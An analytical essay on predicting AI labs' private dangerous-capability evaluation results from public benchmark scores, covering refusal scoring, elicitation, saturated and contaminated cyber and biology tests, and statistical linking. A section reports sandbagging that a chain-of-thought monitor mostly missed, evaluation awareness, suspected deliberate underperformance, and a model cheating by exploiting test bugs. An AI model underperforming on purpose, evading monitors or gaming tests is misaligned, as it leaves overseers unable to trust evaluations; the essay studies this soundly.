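| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 15.0% | 36.4% |

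Whether Astra passed the 80% threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals count. It got 38 of the 60 questions right, got six wrong and refused 16. To reach 80%, it would have needed to get ten of those 16 right. It got 86% of the questions it answered right, so it could probably have done so if the refused questions were typical.

Refused questions may be harder than answered ones, because models refuse questions for their subject, and the most sensitive subjects may also be the most specialised. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives results for its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test that suggest this. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4, released about a year earlier, refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher on those it did answer. Its higher score seems more likely to reflect an easier selection of questions than greater ability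 in the subject. If refused questions tend to be harder, the 57.0% for TroubleshootingBench is too high. SecureBio could check whether refused questions are harder on its own test by scoring GPT-5.5 on only the questions that Opus 4 answered.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. When GPT-5.5 declined a task in SecureBio's agentic tests, it sometimes still produced part of the solution. In one task, every run contained a statement of refusal, yet the model earned points. SecureBio's corrected scores for that set of tasks exclude all runs containing a refusal, including those that earned points. OpenAI has a related problem with what it calls safe completions, which help in part but leave out risky details. It counts these as correct too on its tacit knowledge test.

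Scores that count refusals as correct are poor for comparing models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the largest jumps in the adjusted scores mostly to safety training. An outsider who treated those scores as measures of ability would mistake more frequent refusals for greater capability.

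A chart that mixes the two kinds of score can lead to the opposite mistake. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 appears to do badly on the tacit knowledge test because OpenAI plotted its unadjusted score of 65%. Its adjusted score was 83.8%, almost the same as the 84.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of the new models. OpenAI explains this in the text, but someone copying numbers from the chart could easily miss it.

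### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying to score well, but a model could also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the WMDP experiment, OpenAI also tested whether its models could hide that they were underperforming. When it told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but it caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

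This shows that Astra can underperform without being caught, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The evidence on earlier models is mildly reassuring. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly and found that its accuracy didn't drop.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In Anthropic's audits of its models' behaviour, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this changed the model's behaviour. The audits examine conduct, so the figures can't be used to adjust a score on VCT or ExploitGym. The effect would not necessarily run in one direction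 either. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about what the test was for in about 70% of samples.

These findings, and the limits of prompts, tools and budgets, are a reason to read a low score as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, as OpenAI does with its own results, but only if the model's successes are genuine. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Sol cheated unusually often on software tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR's estimate depended so heavily on how it treated these attempts that it didn't consider the result a robust measurement. Two testers with different rules on cheating could therefore give Sol different scores from identical transcripts.

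Outsiders can also conclude less from comparing scores that are only lower bounds on ability. Suppose Heron scores 60% on a public test and Plover scores 45%. Plover may still be the more capable model if its developer tested it with a poor scaffold. A genuine score of 62% for Plover would be more informative, because weak elicitation could only have hidden further ability. High public scores can therefore support a warning about an undisclosed model even if elicitation was weak, but low scores can support reassurance only if elicitation was strong.

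### Strong elicitation as a remedy

A defender of the method could reply that all developers should use strong elicitation. If each model performed close to its best, differences in prompts and scaffolds would no longer matter. Using the same set-up for every model might even be less fair, since one scaffold can suit some models better than others. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this view some support, because Astra's score barely depended on effort once it had a scaffold designed for it.

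The reply is right about the goal, but it is hard to know when a developer has reached it. Astra's first successful attack on a browser took 29 hours, and nobody knows what it would have achieved in 290 hours. Cost also limits testing. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project in which Anthropic's models built a C compiler for about $20,000, and testers can't spend that much on each of several hundred tasks.

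Developers also have more reason to spend freely on capability tests of their own models than on safety tests. A high score on a coding test helps sell a model, while a high score on a threshold evaluation may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. Comparison tables don't even out these differences. Anthropic, for example, generally takes other developers' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards.

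Outsiders could check the claim of strong elicitation if a card stated the following for each test:

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Variants of one checkpoint can refuse 2% or 100% of requests |
| Number of refusals and how they were scored | One set of answers can give Astra 48%, 57% or 63% |
| Prompt, scaffold, tools and web access | A scaffold alone moved Astra's best score by 37 points |
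| Reasoning effort and limits on time and tokens | Some models gain much more than others from extra effort |
| Attempts per task and how they were combined | Nine scenarios out of ten solved can mean a 59% success rate |
| Gain from the last increase in budget | A score that is still rising is not close to the model's best |

The last item is the most direct evidence of strong elicitation, and cards could provide it with little extra work. If doubling the budget raised a score from 54% to 55%, a reader could reasonably treat the result as near the limit for that set-up. If it raised the score from 40% to 55%, they should expect another tester to get a higher score. OpenAI's effort curves come close to this, but they vary only the effort, so they can't show what a better scaffold would add.

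Some outside organisations already ask for or publish much of this information. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, notes details such as the test environment and elicitation set-up in its index entry on dangerous capability tests. SecureBio checks its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent testing. ARC Prize publishes a configuration file for each model with its reasoning levels and token limits. It keeps tools off unless it declares them in use, and it reports any effort level it omits.

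Readers need these details for the actual run because practice can differ from the general policy. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs on its results page cost more than $17,000.

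## Saturated and contaminated tests

Two models that score 96% and 98% on a public test may differ a good deal in ability. On a test of 200 questions, the first gets eight wrong and the second gets four, half as many. But the 95% margin of error on the two-point gap is more than three points, so a reader couldn't be confident that the second model was better. Strong models have saturated such a test, so the argument's third premise, that the test still separates them, fails.

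The scale compresses near its ceiling because a model can improve only on the questions it still gets wrong. A model that scores 96% gets 24 questions right for every one it gets wrong. A model with twice those odds scores 98%. In the middle of the scale, the same advantage produces a much larger gap:

| Weaker model | Model with twice the odds | Gap | Margin of error for the gap, 200 questions |
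|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 96% | 98.0% | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |

These margins assume that the two models' errors are independent, and they shrink if both models tend to miss the same questions. A longer test also shrinks them, but it would need about 600 questions for the gap in the last row to exceed its margin of error, and Cybench has 40 tasks.

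Mistakes in a test's answer key can lower the score that a perfect model would get. If eight of the 200 official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 96%. A model that scored 98% would have to match at least four of the wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen the key. Unsolvable questions have a similar effect. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, one of its older tests of AI research skills, after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

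### How Cybench ran out of room

Cybench went from very hard to saturated in about 18 months. In the original study of August 2024, the best model found 17.5% of the flags unaided. Later Claude models scored in the 60s, 70s and 90s, according to the website AI World. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the last steps:

| Model | Released | Cybench score |
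|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% |

Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure limits. The 11 points that Opus 4.5 missed therefore amount to about four challenges, and later models could improve only on those. A model that solved all 35 could score anywhere from 87.5% to 100% on the full set, so the five missing challenges might have left a little more room for improvement.

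Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tie on Cybench, but Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a 16-point gap in R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026). CyberGym is a harder public test with 1,507 tasks, in which models reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. An outsider who had only the Cybench scores would have predicted the same private results for both models.

Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in its card for Opus 4.6, as AI World notes, and again in its card for Mythos Preview. AI World describes the 100% for Opus 4.6 as the share of challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts. A model can score 100% on that measure and still fail many individual attempts. But the chart in the Mythos Preview card also gives Opus 4.6 a perfect score for single attempts, so average success rates probably wouldn't have distinguished the two models much better.

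Cybench is still useful for ranking weaker models. If a small company's model scored 40%, an outsider could safely rank it below Opus 4.5 in this kind of hacking. Whether a test is saturated depends on which models the outsider wants to compare.

Some people in the industry think the problem extends to all public cyber tests. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered the tests "totally saturated" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that tests meant to last for years are saturated in months.

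Slater was probably right about the tests of 2025, but newer ones vary. These are the scores on four public cyber tests that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Room above Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 70% | None |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% | 12.5% | 12.0 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | 85.4% | 79.1% | – | 14.6 points |
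| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.0% | 57.6 points |

ExploitGym is the best of the four for comparing Astra with a stronger model. It has 869 challenges, so sampling error is small, and a model gets no credit for partial progress.

### The tests OpenAI retired

By the time OpenAI tested Astra, it had lost confidence in several of its own tests as well as in public ones. The card for Astra gives these decisions and reasons:

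| Test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal capture-the-flag set | Retired | Saturated |
| CVE-Bench | Retired | Saturated |
| VulnLMP, a cyber test | Retired | Newer tests and expert-led trials replace it |
| Predicting which proteins bind | Retired | Some models inferred a hidden detail of the task |
| Designing DNA sequences | Retired | Other models, which may be wrong, grade the designs |
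| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Under consideration | May be saturated |
| TroubleshootingBench | Under consideration | May be approaching saturation |

A saturated test can miss a large difference between models. Sol had scored 96.7% on the capture-the-flag set in July, so Astra could have improved on that by at most 3.3 points. On Sandbox Bench, however, Astra solved ten times as many challenges as Sol.

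The protein test failed for a different reason. Each problem had five candidate proteins, only one of which bound to its target, and OpenAI did not tell the model how many to look for. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of the model worked out that there was only one because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true". Astra still scored 0%, against an indicative threshold of 30%. A reader who saw only that score might have found it very reassuring, although OpenAI no longer trusted the test.

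The two tests under consideration are the only private ones among OpenAI's four High tests in biology. If OpenAI drops them, outsiders who have learned to predict their results from public scores will have no private High tests in biology left to predict.

OpenAI doesn't explain in the Astra card how TroubleshootingBench can be nearly saturated when Astra scored 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. Scores may have stopped rising, perhaps because the remaining questions are ambiguous. Or OpenAI's models may now pass the 36.4% threshold so easily that the test can no longer influence a decision. The first explanation fits the tacit knowledge test, on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra had almost identical adjusted scores of about 84%.

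### VCT and scores that stall below 100%

VCT is still useful for comparing models because scores remain far below 100%. In SecureBio's tests, o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%, GPT-6 Astra 57.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%, a rise of about 17 points in 19 months. The experts' score is 21.6% on SecureBio's chart and 22.1% in OpenAI's card.

Recent models' scores are close together, however. The three-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is smaller than the test's margin of error, about five points, so it is weak evidence that the newer model is better. SecureBio runs each model at least ten times, which reduces the random variation between runs but not the error from having only 322 questions. An outsider can use VCT to tell o3 from GPT-6.2 Astra, but not to rank this autumn's strongest models reliably.

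Nobody knows the highest score a model could legitimately achieve on VCT. Under the test's all-or-nothing scoring, one wrong or disputed statement in the answer key can cost a perfect virologist the whole point. With five statements per question and independent errors in the key, the ceiling would be:

| Statements with a correct official answer | Highest score for a perfect virologist |
|---|---|
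| 98% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |

An error rate of one in ten seems unlikely for questions that experts reviewed before publication. If the rate were one in 20, today's best models would be about 16 points from the ceiling. SecureBio could estimate the rate more precisely by asking new experts to recheck the questions on which strong models are consistently marked wrong.

Scores on another SecureBio test may have levelled off. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, Sol 66.5% and GPT-6 Astra 65.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra improved only modestly, and on two other biology tests it did worse than earlier models. Flat scores could have any of three explanations. The models may have reached the ceiling of the pathogen test, or they may not have become better at this kind of biology. Mowshowitz raises the third possibility about GPT-6.2, whose scores on OpenAI's tests for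 the High threshold fell slightly, which is that the model may recognise the tests and deliberately underperform.

### ExploitBench and its private twin

Scores on a contaminated test can reach the ceiling before models have the ability the test is meant to measure. ExploitBench, for example, uses known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, so a model's training data may include explanations of how to exploit them.

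Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. This is consistent both with the model remembering the answers and with the test having become easy for it. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the score and describes one suspicious case. Astra received a description of a flaw from 2023 and the fix for it, but failed to build a working attack from them. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to take control of the program. ExploitGym would not have credited this, because its judge checks that the model used the intended flaw.

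For an outsider, contamination makes the public score too high as a guide to a private test that uses new flaws, because a model that mostly relies on memory should do worse on those. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, so this difference matters there. Recall can fairly count as part of the skill in attacks on software that nobody has updated, since human experts also draw on old flaws and an attacker would not care whether a model had remembered a method or invented it.

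OpenAI's internal version of the test, which it calls a port, uses only flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. OpenAI published some details of the port in its launch announcement:

| | ExploitBench | Internal port |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 historical ones | 20 from June to August 2026 |
| Target | V8 engine | V8 engine and official Chrome releases |
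| What the score measures | Progress, with partial credit | Rate of full control |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | – |

The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much contamination inflated Astra's score, because the port has a harder target and stricter scoring. OpenAI also warns that some of the port's 20 flaws may not allow full control, in which case no model could score 100%. Sol's result is also too low, because it hit the port's limit of 300 turns. With fewer limits, it scored 11.5%.

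The comparison between the two models is more informative. Astra led Sol by 21.5 points on ExploitBench and by 33.5 on the port, or 27.5 using Sol's higher score. If Astra's lead came mainly from memorised flaws, it should have shrunk on flaws that neither model had seen. It grew instead, probably because Astra's ExploitBench score was too close to the maximum to reflect its full advantage. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have learned from published accounts.

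The port is therefore a useful private counterpart to a public test. It measures nearly the same skill in the same kind of software, and the same company ran the same two models on both. Few other pairs of tests in the cards match so closely. Both models scored far lower on recent flaws, so an outsider's estimate based on the public score is likely to be too high.

But two models are not enough to work out a conversion. Between Sol and Astra, the private score rises by about 1.6 points for every public point. If this line continued downwards, Claude Opus 5, with 70% on ExploitBench, would score about minus 8% on the port. The true relationship must be a curve that flattens near zero, and two points are too few to determine its shape. The problem is worse at the top, where another company's model could also score 100% on ExploitBench but do worse than Astra on the port, or much better.

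The port is also small, with only 20 flaws. If we treat them as a sample of all the recent flaws OpenAI could have chosen, a score of 39% can have a margin of error of up to about 21 points.

Outsiders can't check the result or add a third model because OpenAI has not published the list of 20 flaws. Its results table is also blank for other companies' models. A well-equipped tester could build a similar set from recent public disclosures, but its flaws might be easier or harder. OpenAI could publish its list once the flaws no longer pose a risk. Outsiders could then test models with earlier knowledge cutoffs, but the list would be of little use for later models, which might have learned about the flaws in training.

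OpenAI will have to replace the flaws regularly for the same reason. Outsiders will not be able to compare scores across years unless OpenAI reruns older models on each new set.

Fresh or private questions do not prevent saturation. SRE-Bench takes its 262 challenges from 19 privately developed programs to avoid contamination, yet Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts when OpenAI first included the test in a card. AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, was built without a deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results on it for three models with their cyber safeguards off. Sol never succeeded, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".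 Scores on the network went from the minimum to the maximum in one generation of models, so it could not measure gradual progress.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Most tests in system cards are better suited to showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to showing that it has one. They measure skills that a dangerous task would require, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. A model that does badly at troubleshooting, despite strong elicitation, probably can't guide a novice through the whole task, but a model that does well may still lack other necessary skills.

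Both kinds of inference become weaker as more models pass the test. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that a model with the capability would pass a certain test 95% of the time. How much the result should change the outsider's mind depends on how often models without the capability pass too:

| Share of models without the capability that pass | Chance of the capability after a fail | Chance after a pass |
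|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 70% |
| 50% | 2% | 32% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the last row, a pass barely changes the original estimate of 20%. A fail would still be mildly reassuring, but fails have become rare.

Pass marks based on expert scores assume that a model can't replace an expert as an adviser if it knows less than the expert. Developers can no longer use that argument once a model outscores the experts, even if its score is far from 100%. This happened on VCT in April 2025, when o3 scored about twice the expert average. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% therefore helps an outsider compare it with other models but can't show that it is safe.

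A developer could try to keep a test useful for longer by raising the baseline from the average expert's score to the best expert's. This would not help with VCT, because models have already outscored every expert who took it. It might help with tests whose baselines are probably too low, such as the coding-heavy tasks in ABC-Bench.

Even a score below the expert threshold can be poor evidence that a model lacks a capability. Astra's low score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended may reflect a problem with the test, because scores on it have hardly moved since o3, while models have improved markedly on VCT. This weakens the score as a reason to doubt that Astra can help novices.

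A developer that can no longer rule out a capability may still be unable to confirm it. Several companies were in this position with biological weapons in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra's cyber abilities on August 7, and confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached it. The strongest evidence came from the supervised attacks on a real browser and a real operating system.

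Developers can't stage a comparable demonstration for biological weapons. The nearest substitute is to measure how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work. A higher score on VCT or TroubleshootingBench would not establish whether Astra could help someone make such a weapon, since it is already well above the expert thresholds on both.

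## Predicting a private result from a public score

Even if two models can be compared on one public scale, the outsider still needs the argument's fourth premise, that the public score predicts the private one, and its fifth, that the private result bears on the capability threshold. Educational researchers have worked on the problem of predicting one score from another for decades, because universities and governments often want to compare students who took different exams.

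### Equating, concordance and prediction

Linking means relating scores on one test to scores on another. Mislevy's *Linking Educational Assessments* (1992) and Linn's *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (1993) sorted linking methods by how strong a claim each supports. Holland and Dorans refined the scheme in *Linking and Equating* (2006).

Equating makes two sets of scores interchangeable. An exam board that writes a new version every year wants a 70 to mean the same as it did last year. Holland and Dorans set five requirements for equating. The two versions must measure the same thing, and they must be equally reliable. Converting a score to the other version and back must return the original score. Test-takers must have no reason to prefer either version, and the conversion must be the same for every group of test-takers.

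Concordance pairs scores that have the same rank in a particular population. American colleges use concordance tables for the SAT and the ACT, two admissions tests with similar content but different designs. If a tenth of students score above a certain mark on the SAT and a tenth score above a certain mark on the ACT, the table pairs those two marks. A student who gets one of these scores won't necessarily get the other, and a table made from one group of students may be wrong for another.

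A prediction is a best guess at one score from another, with a range of error. The two tests needn't measure the same thing, as long as their scores are related and the new test-taker resembles the earlier ones. A formula that predicts private scores from public ones can't be reversed to predict public scores from private ones, because the best guess is always closer to the average than the score it starts from. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.6, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on the public test should score about 1.2 standard deviations above average on the private one.

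| Method | What an outsider could conclude | What has to be true | Possible use in system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | The scores are interchangeable | Same skill, same design, equal reliability | Two sets of VCT questions |
| Concordance | The scores have the same rank among these models | Similar skills, one defined population | ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench |
| Prediction | The private score probably lies in this range | A known relationship among similar models | VCT and the protein SHP2 task |

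The outsider needs only a prediction, but a prediction can be too vague to use. If *r* is the correlation between two tests, knowing the first score shrinks the typical error in guessing the second by a share of

1 − √(1 − *r*²).

| Correlation | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.87 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 69% |

Dorans, writing about the SAT and ACT, suggested letting one score stand in for another only if it reduces the standard error of predicting the other by at least 50%. A correlation of 0.7, which most people would call strong, reduces it by about 29%.

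In the late 1990s the US Congress asked whether a statistical link could put the country's many school tests on a single scale. A National Research Council committee concluded in *Uncommon Measures* (1999) that this was not feasible, because the tests differed in content, format, margin of error and consequences for schools and students. Teachers prepare students for the tests that count, which raises those scores without raising the others. AI developers can likewise prepare their models for public benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If so, a link between public and private scores based on other companies' models would predict too high a private score for an open-weight model.

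### Anchor tests

An exam board can compare two groups that took different exams if both also took a common test, called the anchor. Suppose group A averages 60% on the anchor and 70% on exam X, and group B averages 50% on the anchor and 70% on exam Y. Group B seems weaker but scored the same on its exam, so exam Y was probably easier. In system cards, a public benchmark can serve as the anchor and the companies' private tests as the exams.

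The outsider starts with less than the exam board, because the undisclosed model has an anchor score and no exam score. The cards also fall short of most conditions for a good anchor:

| Condition | What happens in system cards |
|---|---|
| The anchor is a small version of the exam | VCT asks about failed experiments; OpenAI's Critical tests ask for predictions of laboratory measurements |
| Everyone takes the anchor in the same way | Formats, scaffolds, attempts and refusals differ |
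| The anchor separates strong test-takers | Cybench and ExploitBench no longer do |
| Hundreds of people or more take each exam | A card usually gives a private score for only a few models |
| The link is the same in every group | Companies' models have different strengths |

OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra allow a rough check of the last condition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70% on ExploitBench. An outsider could draw a straight line through the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra and use it to guess from that 70% how Opus 5 did on two other public cyber tests.

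| Test | Sol | Astra | Prediction for Opus 5 | Opus 5's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | – | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 25.5% | 22.0% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 43.2% | 12.5% |

The guess for ExploitGym is close, but the one for SRE-Bench is 31 points too high. ExploitGym tests much the same skill as ExploitBench, while SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering. Opus 5 may be worse at reverse engineering, may have refused more often, or may have been less suited to OpenAI's set-up. Whatever the cause, an outsider who had seen only OpenAI's models would have badly overestimated an Anthropic model on this test. A guess about a private test could be just as wrong, and nobody outside the company would notice.

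### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

With scores on many benchmarks, an outsider doesn't need every model to take the same anchor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI uses the method for its public ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

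score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, the expected score is 73% with a slope of 1 and 95% with a slope of 3.

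Epoch AI's data show how a test's difficulty affects scores. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test. GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 139, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Models that share no benchmark can still be compared through their overlaps with other models. The fitting process finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Only differences in ability affect the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. They therefore fixed one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5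 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The method resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to link tests based on each person's answer to each question. Ho and colleagues used average scores instead because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new answers. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

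Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks to include a model in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the estimates are still uncertain by a few points. The ECI for o1 is 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so o3 is very probably ahead of o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, from 142.6 to 147.3, overlaps with both.

### Placing a third model from one public score

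The same equation can estimate the private score of Plover, the hypothetical model that scored 45% on a public test of 200 questions. Heron, the reference model, scored 60% on that test and 70% on a private test of 50 questions. With only one reference model, the outsider couldn't tell whether Plover would exceed the private test's indicative threshold of 65%. Suppose a third company now publishes both scores for a stronger model, Egret.

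If the public test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model's ability is the natural logarithm of its odds of a correct answer. For Heron, that is ln(60/40) = 0.41. The same calculation converts a private score for use in the equation.

| Model | Public score | Ability | Private score | Logarithm of private odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 60% | 0.41 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Egret | 80% | 1.39 | 86% | 1.82 |
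| Plover | 45% | −0.20 | ? | ? |

Between Heron and Egret, ability rises by 0.98 and the last column by 0.97, so the private test's slope is about 0.99. The private test's difficulty is then −0.45, somewhat easier than the public test. For Plover, 0.99 × (−0.20 + 0.45) is about 0.25, and σ(0.25) is 56%, so the best estimate of its private result is nine points below the threshold.

The error range depends on which sources of error the outsider counts:

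| Sources of error counted so far | 95% range for Plover's private score |
|---|---|
| Plover answered only 200 public questions | 49–63% |
| The private test has only 50 questions | 41–71% |
| Plover may be unusually good or bad at the private task (typical deviation assumed to be 8 points) | 34–76% |
| Sampling error in Heron's and Egret's scores | 22–85% |

Only the narrowest range lies wholly below 65%. The last source adds so much because Plover is weaker than both reference models. The outsider therefore has to extend the line beyond them, and small errors in those models' scores change its slope. Even the widest range is calculated as if Heron and Egret were typical models. If either were unusually good at the private task, the estimate could be further off.

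More reference models would remove most of the error in the last row. But even if the outsider knew the curve exactly, as in the third row, Plover would still have about a one in five chance of exceeding the threshold. A longer private test and more public tests would narrow the range further.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions of the index

Developers can fit the same kind of equation to private results. Mowshowitz's commentary on the GPT-6.2 card covers an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" (OECI). He discusses it directly after the risk that AI will speed up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold in that area.

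Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as an "internal fork of ECI". The day after publishing the card, Anthropic changed the version's name there to distinguish it from Epoch AI's public leaderboard. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these with Epoch AI's public data, but so few results connect the two sets that its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to ability over time and compares their slopes.

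Outsiders can rerun the public index because Ho and colleagues have released their code and Epoch AI publishes much of its data. They can't do the same for Anthropic's version without the internal scores. To check OpenAI's version, they would need a list of the tests it uses and every model's score on each. If some of those tests are internal, outsiders could check the calculation but not the scores from those tests.

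These indices could still help outsiders. A developer that has fitted public and private tests together already has an estimate of how scores on one predict scores on the other. It could publish a private test's slope, difficulty and typical prediction error without revealing any questions. An outsider could then estimate Plover's score on that test with far more confidence than two reference models allow.

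Indices built from different tests can disagree, though. In Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 is two to three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* compares results from cyber tests and finds that Mythos Preview is on trend or a few weeks ahead, and essentially tied with GPT-5.5. The two analyses differ by about half a year on Mythos Preview, so an outsider should check whether a conclusion still holds with a different set of tests.

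### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Real pairs of public and private results are rare. The best-documented pairs in biology come from Sol and Astra, which OpenAI and SecureBio both tested within about three months. If VCT predicted the other biology tests well, scores on those tests should have risen along with the VCT score.

| Test | Run by | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | SecureBio | About 54% | 57.8% |
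| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | SecureBio | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | SecureBio | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Packaging of viral-vector variants (AAV), rank correlation | OpenAI | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Function of SHP2 variants, R² | OpenAI | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry by coronaviruses, composite score | OpenAI | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Protein binding, since retired | OpenAI | 7.6% | 0.0% |
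| DNA sequence design, since retired | OpenAI | 13.7% | 11.3% |

Of the seven tests below VCT, only SHP2 improved, and the gain would have been half as large if OpenAI had reported the lower of Astra's two results.

SecureBio's own tests don't move together consistently either. HPCT has the same multiple-response format as VCT. In WCB, models write answers to questions about niche knowledge that SecureBio thinks only a handful of specialists in the world have. SecureBio's reports allow a comparison over three successive releases:

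| Change | VCT | HPCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | About +2 points | +1.8 | About +9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | About +4 | −0.6 | −6.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | About +3 | Slightly up | Down |

VCT rose by a few points each time, while WCB rose sharply once and then fell twice. An outsider predicting the change in WCB from VCT would have got the direction wrong two times out of three. SecureBio also found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), and describes the overall change as mixed.

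These pairs show that a model with a higher VCT score doesn't always do better on other biology tests, but they can't show how strong the usual relationship is. The eight results for Sol and Astra come from one pair of models, and with two models the correlation between any two tests can only be 1 or −1. A correlation of 0.8 across five models would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.99. Across 30 models, the interval would be about 0.6 to 0.9.

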